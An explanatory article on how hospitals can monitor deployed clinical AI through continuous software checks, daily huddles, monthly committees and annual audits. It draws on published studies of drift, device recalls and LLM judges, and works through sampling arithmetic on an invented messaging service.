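# Safety reviews of deployed clinical AI: continuous monitoring, daily huddles, monthly committees and annual audits

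## What is being overseen, and why one review is not enough

Clinical AI is software that uses a trained model to help care for patients. It may estimate a patient's risk, mark a suspicious scan or draft a reply to a message. A hospital or other provider that uses such software has to keep checking that the whole *service* is safe. The service includes the model, the staff who act on its output, the workflow around them, and the software that feeds the model and displays its results, all as they operate with real patients.

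Providers can split the checking among four regular reviews, or *layers*: continuous monitoring by software, a short daily meeting (a huddle), a monthly committee and an annual audit. There are four because services fail at very different speeds. A broken data feed can do damage within minutes, while harm to a small group of patients may take a year of cases to detect. The four-layer design combines hospital practice with software engineering. It is not a published standard, and no published study appears to have tested the four layers together.

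### Three kinds of service

A risk-prediction model uses data from the health record to estimate a risk, such as the chance that a patient will develop sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. One of the most widely deployed is the Early Detection of Sepsis Model from Epic, a vendor of electronic health records. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, its second version uses age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nurses' assessments, medication and procedures. Such a model is one part of a larger system. *DEPLOYR*, which describes how Stanford runs its own models inside the record, lists a source of data, a trigger that starts each calculation, an engine that runs the model, a link to the record and a dashboard for tracking performance.

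How staff respond to a model matters as much as the model itself. *AI Monitoring*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a health-care quality organization, describes a model that predicted which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The model passed the usual accuracy test, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, but most of the patients it flagged as high-risk were not readmitted. A team that gets ten alerts a week for one or two real readmissions will soon ignore them all, and the service then fails even though the algorithm has no defect.

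In British breast screening, two people read every mammogram. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google imaging tool that could take the second reader's place. The tool gives each case a score, and a cut-off on that score determines which women are recalled for more tests. Somebody has to choose the cut-off using old data, and it can go wrong even if the model itself has not got worse.

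A service built on a large language model, a system that produces text in reply to text, has more parts that can change. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) lists the model, its instructions, its tools and the record templates it reads; a change to any of them changes the clinical system. If a second language model grades the first one's output, that grader also changes whenever its developer updates it or someone revises its scoring rubric. IHI considers good practice for monitoring these services unsettled, because standard accuracy measures do not fully apply to text, which can be incomplete or unsafe as well as wrong.

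### Why approval before launch does not settle safety

Approval rests on tests of one version of a system, using data from a particular place and time. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized by August 2024. Forty-three were later recalled, and the most common problems concerned how people used the devices (12 devices), the software (11) and the output (10). These counts are a poor guide to how often clinical AI fails, because 29 of the 43 recalled products combined software with hardware, and a recall requires that somebody noticed the problem and traced it to the device. The timing is more informative, as the median recall came 458 days after the FDA had authorized the device.

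Patients and equipment change in the meantime. Kelly and colleagues installed their system at 12 London screening sites in 2023 without letting its output affect anyone's care. They had set the recall cut-off using data from 2016. After about two weeks, the AI was marking 11.3% of women for recall at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The team adjusted the cut-off, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The model still ranked cases as well as before, but the data to which the cut-off was applied had changed. In the older data, too, the AI's recall rate was 10.9% on one manufacturer's newer scanner and 6.3% on its predecessor.

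The general name for this is *drift*, a change over time in the input data, in clinical practice or in the relation between them that alters how well the system performs. Drift can be hard to distinguish from a change in how outcomes are measured. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* used past records to simulate how models age, and found that the predicted risks for sepsis and delirium drifted away from the observed rates. The paper suggested that the cause might be changes in how hospitals assign the discharge codes used to label those two conditions. It labelled kidney injury with a rule based on laboratory values, which is less open to such changes. The paper did not test this explanation.

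Changes to connected software can also cause failures, a problem hospitals knew about before machine learning arrived. Rule-based alerts in health records break when somebody changes a data code or a module elsewhere, as *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* recounts, and an alert that has stopped firing can go unnoticed for a long time. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* also lists new clinical recommendations and new hospital policies as causes. With learned models, a software change can improve or worsen performance. After an update to ultrasound imaging software, two breast-cancer models did better on the new data and a third did worse, according to *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning*.

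Vendors also replace the model itself. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran two versions of Transpara, a commercial mammography system, on the same 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. The older version gave its top risk score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. The newer version also gave the top score to more of the false alarms, in which radiologists had recalled a woman who turned out to have no cancer (31.4%, up from 25.2%). Of the 200 cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, the older version gave 90 the top score and the newer one 89, but 23 had gained the top score and 24 had lost it, which a hospital comparing only the totals would have missed.

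Finally, the tool may change the workflow and the outcomes around it, as the National Academy of Medicine's *An Artificial Intelligence Code of Conduct for Health and Medicine* (2025) points out. Tests before launch can hardly cover these changes.

Sources differ on whether these changes mean decline. Five radiology societies, in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, told users to expect even a locked model, one that does not learn in use, to get worse over time. *High Time for Pathology AI* treats decline as a risk, not a certainty. Vela and colleagues found degradation in 91% of 128 model-dataset pairs, but *High Time for Pathology AI* cautions that the pairs came from several fields and that the figure does not estimate how many pathology tools will degrade. The evidence better supports treating decline as a risk, since both the ultrasound update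 and the new Transpara version brought gains along with losses. A provider should plan for performance to change and measure locally whether it has improved or worsened.

### Failures by speed

A *fault* is a defect in the model, software, data or workflow that can produce unsafe output. Some faults become detectable sooner than others.

An outage or a broken data feed shows within minutes. On July 19, 2024, a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. The fault had nothing to do with AI, but it shows how quickly and widely hospital systems can fail. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals with available data. Of the 1,098 disrupted services examined, 239 were patient-facing, and the median observed downtime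 for record-system connections was 5.1 hours. An AI service that needs the record would have lost its inputs. Only continuous monitoring, with a person on call, is fast enough for failures like these.

A bad update is harder to spot when it doesn't crash the service. For example, the drafts might start leaving out patients' allergies while every technical check still passes. Clinicians may notice within hours or days, before any dashboard shows a change, and they can report it at the daily huddle.

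Drift develops over weeks to months, so checking for it is work for the monthly committee. Daily checks do not help much because ordinary variation hides the trend. Kelly and colleagues found that the women who came for screening varied widely from week to week, and that only 73 of 9,266 cases were cancers.

Harm that is rare or confined to a small group of patients can take a year or more of cases to detect. The retrospective part of the same study covered 115,973 women, but the 1,132 of mixed ethnicity had too few cancers to establish how well the AI performed for them. In this group, the AI's sensitivity, the share of cancers it caught, was 4.8 percentage points below the first reader's, with a margin of error from 16 points below to no difference. An annual audit can pool enough cases to narrow such a margin, though one provider's cases for the year may still be too few for the smallest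 groups.

These speeds assume that somebody is looking. For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 people who work on clinical AI. One had worked at an institution where a laboratory system gave wrong results for six months, until a researcher remarked that the data made no sense. Other institutions may also be unaware of errors. When ECRI (2026), a patient-safety nonprofit, surveyed 124 people, mostly quality, safety, risk and compliance leaders, 31% had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and another 35% were unsure whether they had. Nine percent reported an AI error that reached a patient or affected a decision.

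### Roles and terms

Owens and colleagues describe a "responsibility vacuum" in which several professions take part in running an AI tool but none claims the job of maintaining it. IHI's *AI Governance* observes that because federal regulation in the United States is thin, the health system, not the vendor or the regulator, is accountable for validating what it uses. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) still makes developers responsible for tracking drift and system stability, while the adopting organization monitors safety in the clinical workflow, but it warns that data silos may get in the way.

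Named people are the obvious remedy. Some organizations in IHI's group assign each model to a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional. The American Medical Association, in AMA's *Your organization has rolled out the health AI tool. What’s next?*, also wants a clinical champion on the monitoring team. The four-layer design uses three roles:

- The *clinical owner* is the clinician accountable for the service's safe use in care.
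- The *technical owner* is accountable for the system's operation, versions and data.
- The *safety lead* runs the safety reviews and keeps the *hazard log*, the running record of known ways the service could harm patients, with the controls and the owner for each.

A small clinic may have to give one person two of these jobs. The technical owner is a poor choice for safety lead, because they would be reviewing their own work.

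The reviews also need a few fixed terms:

- A *safety event* is an occurrence that harmed a patient or could have done so. A *near miss* is a safety event that somebody caught before it caused harm.
- An *exposure* is one patient interaction that a fault affects, whether or not harm follows.
- The *override rate* is the share of AI recommendations that clinicians reject or change.
- A *threshold* is a value, fixed in advance, at which a named person must take a named action. (The value that sorts a model's scores is a cut-off.)
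- *Escalation* means passing a finding to a person or body with more authority.
- The *fallback workflow* is the way care continues when the AI is off.
- *Change control* is the rule that no change to the service goes live without defined tests and approval.
- A *triggered review* starts because of an event, such as an incident or a software update, and not because of the calendar.
- The *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that the service is acceptably safe for a stated use.

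### The four layers and where they come from

| Layer | Failure it is best placed to see | Who attends | What they examine | What they may decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring | Outage or broken data feed (minutes) | No meeting: software runs the checks and alerts an on-call engineer and an on-call clinician | Uptime, errors, missing inputs, volume and type of output | Pause the service and start the fallback workflow; return to the previous version |
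| Daily huddle | Bad software update (hours to days) | Safety lead, clinical owner, technical owner, clinicians who use the service | Alarms, safety events, near misses and unusual overrides since the last huddle; changes due that day | Pause or restrict the service; give a problem an owner; open a triggered review; escalate |
| Monthly committee | Drift (weeks to months) | A senior clinician as chair, the three role-holders, a statistician or data scientist, quality and compliance staff, a patient representative | Trends in performance and override rate, results by patient group, completed incident reviews, the hazard log | Change a cut-off or a threshold; approve or refuse an update; narrow the permitted use |
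| Annual audit | Rare or subgroup harm (up to a year) | Auditors who do not run the service, with clinical and statistical expertise | A year of pooled cases, the safety case, the work of the other three layers | Recommend that the provider's board renew, limit or withdraw approval |

The meetings come from clinical governance, the routines hospitals use to oversee quality of care: huddles, case conferences on patients who came to harm, quality committees and clinical audit. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* compares monitoring health AI to the professional practice evaluation of clinicians and to quality control for imaging equipment. Some of these routines depend on a human doing the work. Radiology departments run discrepancy audits of their reports, but *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* notes that departments lose this check when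 an AI reports normal X-rays alone. It suggests that radiologists read a random sample of those X-rays, and says adverse-event reports are unlikely to help much because people rarely file them for medical devices.

The rest comes from software assurance: automatic monitoring, on-call engineers, post-incident reviews and control over releases. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* recommends that each clinical release have a locked model version and a record of the data and software behind it, because preprocessing code or a data interface can alter the output as much as the model can. *High Time for Pathology AI* calls for a responsible approver and a rollback plan for every update. But engineering checks have a poor record on their own. In 2016, Wright and colleagues concluded that malfunctions in clinical decision support were widespread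 and that existing testing and monitoring did not catch them before they reached users (quoted in *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*).

The published framework most similar to this design is in use at Stanford Health Care and is described in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025). It divides monitoring into system integrity (whether the system is running and whether changes in the surrounding IT have disrupted it), performance (whether it is still accurate) and impact (whether it still benefits clinicians and patients). For each metric, a monitoring plan states when to review it, who must act on a change and what that person should do.

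The daily, monthly and annual intervals have no such authority behind them. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* reports that US and European regulators urge monitoring but do not specify methods for detecting drift. IHI asks for "a defined cadence" without naming one. In 2024, only 58.1% of US hospitals did any monitoring after implementation, according to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*.

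### An invented service

Whether a review interval is short enough depends on how much work the service does, so the calculations use a hypothetical service built on a large language model. It answers 2,000 patient messages and drafts 400 treatment recommendations a day, and clinicians accept or override each recommendation. These are round numbers and don't come from a real hospital.

A year of daily operation produces 730,000 messages and 146,000 recommendations. The override rate covers only the recommendations, so the messages need some other check. A fault that spoils 1% of the messages causes 20 exposures a day. A fault that spoils one recommendation in 10,000 causes, on average, one exposure every 25 days, or about 15 a year.

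## How often to review: delay, volume and rare faults

A fault does more damage the longer it runs before anyone finds it. When it strikes at a steady rate, a simple product gives the number of exposures to expect before discovery:

*expected exposures = volume × fault rate × average delay*

Volume is the number of interactions per day, the fault rate is the share of them that the fault spoils, and the delay is the number of days from the fault's start to its discovery. If the invented service answers 2,000 messages a day and a fault spoils one in 1,000, there are two exposures a day. The fault can start at any time between two reviews, so on average it has run for half the interval by the next review. If a review always catches the fault, the provider can expect about one exposure before a daily review, 30 before a monthly one and 365 before an annual one.

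Exposures continue after discovery until somebody acts. If a daily huddle finds the fault but waits a week for a decision, the expected total rises from one exposure to 15, and the provider loses much of the benefit of meeting daily.

### Reading a sample

Reviewers have to read all 2,000 messages to be certain of noticing the fault. Included Health, a US virtual-care company, reads every interaction daily, but a provider without enough staff to do this has to read a sample, which can miss the fault.

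If a fault spoils a share *p* of the messages, a randomly chosen message is sound with probability 1 − p, and *n* of them are all sound with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is therefore:

*1 − (1 − p)^n*

If a fault affects one in 1,000 messages, a reviewer who reads 50 messages has about a 5% chance of seeing it at least once. Reading 50 a day for 30 days raises the chance to 78%. Reaching 95% takes about 3,000 messages, or 60 days at the same rate.

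With a fault this rare, meeting more often helps little unless staff also read more. The table compares two teams that read the same number of messages, one reading 50 every day and the other reading 1,500 recent messages once a month. The calculation assumes that both teams recognize every faulty message they read, and that the fault continues until somebody reads a faulty message.

| Messages the fault spoils | Exposures per day | Expected exposures before discovery, reading 50 daily | Expected exposures before discovery, reading 1,500 monthly |
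|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 200 | 101 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 20 | 41 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 40 | 47 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 | 40 | 40 |

A fault in one of every ten messages almost always shows up in a sample of 50, so the number of exposures depends on how soon somebody reads the sample. Monthly reading leads to 30 times as many exposures as daily reading. A fault in one of every 10,000 messages takes about 200 days to find, whether the team reads daily or monthly. A team that reads one message in 40 will let about 40 faulty ones go out for each one it sees. To catch rare faults sooner, the provider has to read more messages or choose them better.

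Long windows also help reviewers find patterns, because they usually need several faulty cases before they can tell what those cases have in common. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes an audit of the errors that clinicians and language models make on the same cases. It calculates that reviewers must read about 1,000 cases to find ten instances of a serious harm with a prevalence near 1%, and calls this the minimum for detection. Finding ten instances of the one-in-10,000 fault would take about 100,000 cases, and reviewers reading 50 messages a day would find about two in a year.

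### What a clean sample shows

Most daily samples will contain no fault, and reviewers can easily read too much into that. Under the *rule of three*, if *n* randomly chosen cases contain no fault, the upper 95% confidence limit on the fault rate *p* is about 3/n. The rule follows from the sampling formula because a sample has a 5% chance of containing no fault when (1 − p)^n = 0.05, and for small *p* the solution is close to 3/n.

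Drug-safety researchers use the rule to plan studies. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of 1,250 patients given a painkiller. With no liver events among them, the researchers could have been 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* applies the rule to samples above 30 and warns that a count of zero also depends on how thoroughly the researchers looked.

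If a daily huddle at the invented service finds no faults in yesterday's sample of 50 messages, the fault rate could still be as high as 6%, or 120 faulty messages a day. If a month's sample of 1,500 messages has no faults, the upper limit falls to 0.2%, or four a day. After a year without faults in the samples, it falls to about one in 6,000.

The rule also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes, but the limits are much looser. If patients with kidney disease send 4% of the messages, a month's sample includes about 60 of theirs, and finding no faults in those is still consistent with a fault rate as high as 5%. A year's sample includes 730, which lowers the limit to 0.4%. This is the main statistical argument for an annual audit, although the pooled figure means little if the service changed substantially during the year.

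### Choosing what to read

Staff can find more faults with the same amount of reading if they focus on the messages most likely to contain them. Suppose an automatic filter flags 100 messages a day and catches 80% of the faults. The flagged messages then include, on average, 1.6 of the day's two faulty ones, a fault rate 16 times that of all messages. Reading 50 of the 100 gives about a 55% chance of seeing the fault that day, compared with 5% for 50 messages picked at random from the day's total. The expected number of exposures before discovery falls from 40 to about three.

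Published tests support targeted review, though with smaller gains. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) compared ways to choose which of a language model's decisions about patients' lines of treatment clinicians should check. To reduce the remaining errors to 5%, clinicians had to review 81.9% of the cohort in random order, 62.2% when they started with the decisions in which the model reported least confidence, and 44.6% with the method being tested. These figures probably understate how much targeting would help a huddle, because correcting nearly all errors takes far more reading than finding the first example of a fault.

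Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, had one model answer cardiology questions and a smaller, older one check each claim against the guidelines. They audited all 606 flags by hand and found that about half were real errors. An expert's blind review of 100 claims that the checker had accepted put the error rate among accepted claims at 3.2%, so a flagged claim was roughly 15 times as likely to be wrong. But a single run of the checker found only 35.6% to 41.2% of the true errors, compared with the 80% in the example. Three runs together found 71% to 80%, so a provider can catch more errors by running its filter several times if it accepts more flags.

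The information a filter receives matters at least as much, and one that reads only the outgoing message is a poor basis for targeting. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) copied correct runs of AI agents working in a simulated health record and planted one error in each of the 416 copies. Six language models then judged the originals and the copies. When given only the agent's final answer, the judges flagged 56% of the correct runs and could not distinguish them from the faulty ones. When given the full run, including the data returned by the record, a majority of the judges caught 87% of the planted errors. Adding a rule-based checker raised this to 97%.

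Even a good filter produces mostly false flags when faults are rare. Ghafouri calculates that 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be real if 1% of runs were faulty. At the same error rates, about 3% would be real if one run in 1,000 were faulty. The invented filter does somewhat worse, at 1.6%, so the example doesn't exaggerate the share of flags that are real.

### Where the arithmetic misleads

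The 80% catch rate averages over kinds of fault, and a filter may catch almost all of one kind and almost none of another. In Ghafouri's test, the majority of judges caught every wrong-patient error but only 35% of the cases in which the agent misreported a value from the record. Adding judges helped little because their mistakes largely overlapped.

Language models have particular trouble detecting omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, removed facts from clinical notes and asked language models to compare each note with the transcript of the consultation. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the models scored 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions, against 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content. They did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Even so, the most sensitive version of this method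 caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 6.2% of sound ones.

Suppose an update makes the invented service leave a drug warning out of one message in 1,000. A filter with the error rates of that version would flag about 125 messages a day, and reading 50 of them would give about a 26% chance of seeing the fault, still five times the chance from reading 50 messages at random. A filter that cannot detect the fault at all is worse than no filter, because staff who read only flagged messages will never see it.

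The remedy is to choose some of the messages at random. If staff read 40 flagged messages and ten random ones a day, their daily chance of catching a fault the filter can detect falls from 55% to about 48%, but they have about a 26% chance of finding a one-in-1,000 fault that the filter cannot detect within a month. The provider can also use the random messages to estimate the overall fault rate, which it cannot do from flagged messages alone. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives a formula for how many human reviews such an estimate needs when a model has already graded the output. The formula depends on a pilot study of how well the model's grades predict human ones, and if the pilot overstates this, the estimate will be less precise than planned.

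Readers miss faults too. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* describes a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which 20 primary care physicians received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply with an error.

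If a reader notices a share *s* of the faults they read, the chance of detection becomes 1 − (1 − ps)^n. With *s* at 30%, roughly the rate in that simulation, reading a month's sample of 1,500 random messages has a 36% chance of revealing the one-in-1,000 fault instead of 78%, and a 95% chance takes about 10,000 messages instead of 3,000. The upper limit given by the rule of three rises by the same factor. Reviewers assigned to look for faults and given time to do so should do better than physicians clearing an inbox, but a provider shouldn't assume that they catch everything. It can measure *s* by planting known errors in test copies of messages, as Ghafouri did with the automated judges.

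Human review works for at least some errors. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, cites a fall in the share of notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked them. It adds that omissions may be particularly hard to spot. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, so it is unclear whether people share the models' weakness at detecting omissions.

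Multiplying the miss rates of filter and reader would also be a mistake, because it assumes that they miss faults independently. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* warns against assuming this of clinicians and language models, since the same cases can mislead both. If a filter misses 20% of faults and a reader misses 70%, 14% of faults would get past both if their misses were independent, but the true share could be as high as 20%.

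Finally, real faults tend to cluster. An average of two exposures a day could mean 60 on the one day of the month when a medication feed fails. All 60 messages might go out before that evening's review, and a monthly team that samples a different day will see none of them. A fault can also cluster in a group of patients. If it affects only people with a rare condition, who send 1% of the messages, a fault in one in 1,000 messages overall affects one in ten of theirs. A reviewer who read 50 messages from that group would almost certainly find it, but one who read 50 from the whole traffic usually would not. Providers should therefore draw part of the sample from groups they have reason to worry about, and spread their reading over nights and weekends.

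### Setting the intensity by risk

The exposure formula does not account for the severity of an error, which should also affect how often a tool is reviewed. IHI advises health systems to sort their AI tools into risk tiers and to review the higher tiers more often. A model that influences treatment of acutely ill patients belongs in a higher tier than one that helps to schedule appointments. IHI does not specify how often to review each tier.

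A provider can choose a review interval by first deciding how many exposures to a fault it will accept, which should be fewer for more severe harm. If it will accept an average of ten exposures to a rare fault, and staff read messages at random, they have to read one in ten, or 200 a day, and staff hours become a constraint. If it will accept only one, random sampling is not enough, and the provider has to read every message, build a better filter or have a clinician approve each message before it is sent.

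If a fault takes equally long to find, it causes ten times as many exposures in a service with ten times the traffic. Staff there also have to read ten times as many messages to review the same share.

More faulty outputs reach patients when no clinician checks them first. The hypothetical service sends its messages without a clinician's approval, but clinicians accept or override each treatment recommendation. The messages therefore need closer review if the potential harm is similar. Clinician approval is still only a partial safeguard, since 70% of errors would get through if clinicians caught 30%.

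A review can help a patient affected by an error only if it happens while staff can still correct the error. Staff may have weeks to fix a misbooked appointment, but a wrong insulin dose can cause harm within hours, before even the next daily huddle.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) shows how much review intervals can differ within one service. Its framework for human oversight has three layers. Real-time oversight corrects individual outputs, systemic oversight looks for patterns across cases, and compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. In the paper's example of automated insulin delivery, patients check the system several times an hour, while clinicians review the accumulated data every quarter. The framework is a planning tool, and although Gaube and colleagues filled in its template for four fields, including air traffic control and radiology,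 they did not measure whether oversight organized this way prevents harm. They also note that people are bad at long periods of passive monitoring, which is a reason to have software do the constant monitoring and keep human reviews short.

### Stepping down and back up

Little is known about a new service's fault rate, so it makes sense to review it intensively at first and less intensively later. Hospitals already do this with clinicians. *The Viral Spread of Health Care Financialization* reports that the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, requires a period of focused review when a clinician gains new privileges (permission to do a certain kind of work). The Commission's standard also gives examples of what should trigger a review, such as infection rates, complaints and sentinel events (the most serious safety events). Ongoing evaluation follows the focused period. *Optimizing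 Professional Practice Evaluation to Enable a Nonpunitive Learning Health System Approach* notes that hospitals must have a process for this but may decide the details of peer review themselves.

*One-Size-Fits All* describes how one institution reviewed clinicians who were new to telemedicine. The division head or medical director reviewed a set number of each clinician's encounters, then the department took over with its usual ongoing evaluation. A fixed number of cases is better than a fixed number of weeks because it guarantees a known amount of evidence.

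The invented service could follow the same pattern. Staff might read 200 random messages a day until they have read 3,000 without finding a serious fault. This would take at least 15 days and put the upper limit on the rate of such faults at 0.1%. They could then drop to 50 a day. These numbers are illustrative and are not taken from any standard, and 3,000 messages will include few from small patient groups. Staff should not stop reading altogether, because users are likely to keep changing how they phrase their questions as they gain experience, well beyond the initial learning period, according to *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*.

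A vendor can replace a model overnight, so the analogy with a surgeon who has passed focused review holds only until the model changes. Larsen and colleagues' mammography comparison suggests that fault-free cases from an old version are weak evidence about a new one, so the count should restart from zero after a substantial update.

Other events should also return the service to intensive review:

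- The provider extends the service to a new site, patient group or use.
- Staff report a serious safety event, or several near misses of the same kind.
- The override rate or the number of complaints crosses a threshold set with a control chart, a method for separating real change from ordinary variation.
- Somebody changes the filter or replaces the reviewers, which makes earlier estimates of how much they catch unreliable.

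### Scheduled and triggered reviews

Gaube and colleagues distinguish continuous monitoring, scheduled monitoring and monitoring triggered by an event. In their example, an AI tool helps find bleeding on head CT scans. The radiologist checks its output case by case. Senior radiologists and safety staff meet weekly or monthly to look for trends, and they also meet after an incident, a sudden shift in performance or a system update. Compliance staff combine periodic audits with reviews after serious incidents or notices from a regulator.

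Triggered reviews prevent the most exposures when the provider knows about the event in advance. Suppose an update introduces the one-in-1,000 fault on the day after a monthly committee meeting. If the committee finds it at the next meeting, 29 days later, 58 exposures will have occurred. A review the day after the update could limit exposures to about two, but only if reviewers read enough extra messages to find the fault. A sample of 50 would probably miss it, and a 95% chance of finding it requires 3,000 messages, which is a day and a half of traffic.

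An event cannot trigger a review if nobody notices it. Missing warnings may never lead to a complaint, and a vendor may change a component without telling the hospital. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* also argues that complaints and sentinel events are unlikely to be sufficient on their own, and calls for proactive monitoring as well. It gives a different reason, which is the complexity of generative AI in health, where real questions differ from test questions and users' habits keep changing. Scheduled reviews are a way to look for faults that nobody has reported. They also provide ordinary cases to compare with incidents, because incidents alone cannot show how often the service goes wrong.

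A small service may do better to schedule reviews by volume than by date. If a clinic's AI answers 20 messages a day, a monthly committee would see only 600 new messages at a time. It could say little about a fault that affects one message in 1,000, which would occur about once every 50 days. The clinic could read every message and hold a formal trend review after every 3,000 messages, or every 150 days at that volume, with an earlier review after any update or safety event.

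## Continuous monitoring: what is measured and when an alarm should sound

Software can continuously check every interaction with a service without anyone having to read it. It can confirm within seconds that the service is running, but it may take months to learn whether a recommendation was right. Most alarms therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, and a provider has to decide in advance how much of it is enough to trigger an alarm.

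### A review time, an owner and an action

At Stanford, Keyes and colleagues attach a review time, an owner and an action to every metric. Few other institutions have been as strict. Most of the institutions covered in interviews by Owens and colleagues monitored their models ad hoc. A chief medical informatics officer at a major academic center recalled that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything", and that the center first responded by checking once a year.

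For the invented service, part of a monitoring plan that uses Stanford's three groups of metrics might look like this:

| Metric | Group | Known after | Reviewed | Owner | Action at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to a test message | Integrity | Seconds | Every minute | Technical owner | Start the fallback workflow and repair the service |
| Share of patients with no medication list | Integrity | Minutes | Hourly | Technical owner | Hold treatment recommendations until the feed works |
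| Share of messages that advise urgent care | Performance | Hours | Daily | Clinical owner | Read a sample of that day's messages |
| Override rate | Performance | Hours | Daily | Clinical owner | Read the overridden recommendations and look for a common cause |
| Drug reactions after accepted recommendations | Performance | Weeks to months | Monthly | Safety lead | Review the cases and update the hazard log |
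| Clinician time saved | Impact | Months | Quarterly | Clinical owner | Reconsider whether the service is worth keeping |

Monitoring each row takes staff time, and Keyes and colleagues say the effort and expense are a problem for health systems with limited resources. They also warn that people in complex organizations often define success in conflicting ways, so impact is probably the hardest group to agree on.

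### Uptime, errors and input data

The first sign of an outage may be that messages stop arriving. At 2,000 messages a day, the invented service handles about 14 in an average ten minutes. If they arrived at random at the same rate around the clock, the chance of none in ten minutes would be about one in a million. At night, when perhaps ten an hour arrive, an empty ten minutes happens almost one time in five. An alarm for missing messages therefore needs limits that depend on the hour. A simpler solution is for the monitoring software to send a test message every minute and raise an alarm when no reply comes.

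Software can also monitor input data before a model produces any output, by counting empty fields, measuring how old the data are and checking that values fall in their usual range. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, compared four AI systems at one large healthcare organization with their own results before launch. Missing inputs and late data gave early signs of decline, while records of patients' outcomes became available later. Decline was also more strongly and consistently associated with changes in the availability and timing of data than with changes in the patient population. The study covered only four systems at one organization, and the association doesn't establish that missing or late data caused the decline. Still, these measurements need few resources and can be made before outcomes are known.

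The Mayo Clinic has published an unusually frank account of what such checks catch. In 2018 it introduced Control Tower, a model that predicts which inpatients at two hospitals in Rochester, Minnesota, need palliative care, which aims to relieve the suffering caused by serious illness. *Improving time to palliative care review with predictive modeling* reports that a human operator reviews the model's predictions and records an assessment. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes two years of monitoring, up to July 2023. The model used 126 input features and ran about 80,000 times a day. Four team members took monthly turns checking a dashboard every Monday and Thursday, which took five to ten minutes when nothing was wrong. The model's developer did not take a turn, because their main task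 was to retrain the model if the others found a problem.

The team published a sample of 14 errors from 2019 to 2023, 13 of which concern infrastructure. For example, somebody rebooted a server without telling the team, an upgrade of the health record caused model errors, and a database finished its nightly update late, which disrupted the morning's scores. The other error was harder to see, as the model appeared to be receiving fewer and fewer troponin tests, which detect damage to heart muscle. The clinic had adopted a new laboratory code for the test, and results with that code never reached the model because the code was absent from the training data. The team fixed the fault by linking the new code to the old feature. Faust and colleagues compiled the sample from old emails, so it cannot show how often each kind of error occurs, and it omits any that nobody noticed.

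Clinicians received color-coded messages about the tool's status. Blue meant the tool was working normally, and green meant its layout had changed slightly. Yellow meant scores might be out of date and clinicians could decide whether to use them. Red meant staff should not use the tool until the team had repaired it.

If staff check the dashboard only twice a week and a feature vanishes on a Thursday afternoon, the model could run roughly 300,000 times before anyone looks on Monday. An automatic alarm prevents this delay if somebody is on call to answer it.

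### Outputs and overrides

Once the model has run, software can compare the model's output with its usual output. Control Tower's dashboard plotted each day's risk scores for the past two weeks and compared them with the scores on the training data. Kelly and colleagues used a similar signal, the AI's recall rate, to catch the badly placed cut-off in London.

However, a steady distribution of scores is weak evidence that the AI is working correctly. If a software bug assigned each patient's score to the next patient on the list, the day's distribution would not change. Catching such an error requires judging individual cases, and a group at Stanford has built a set of models to do this.

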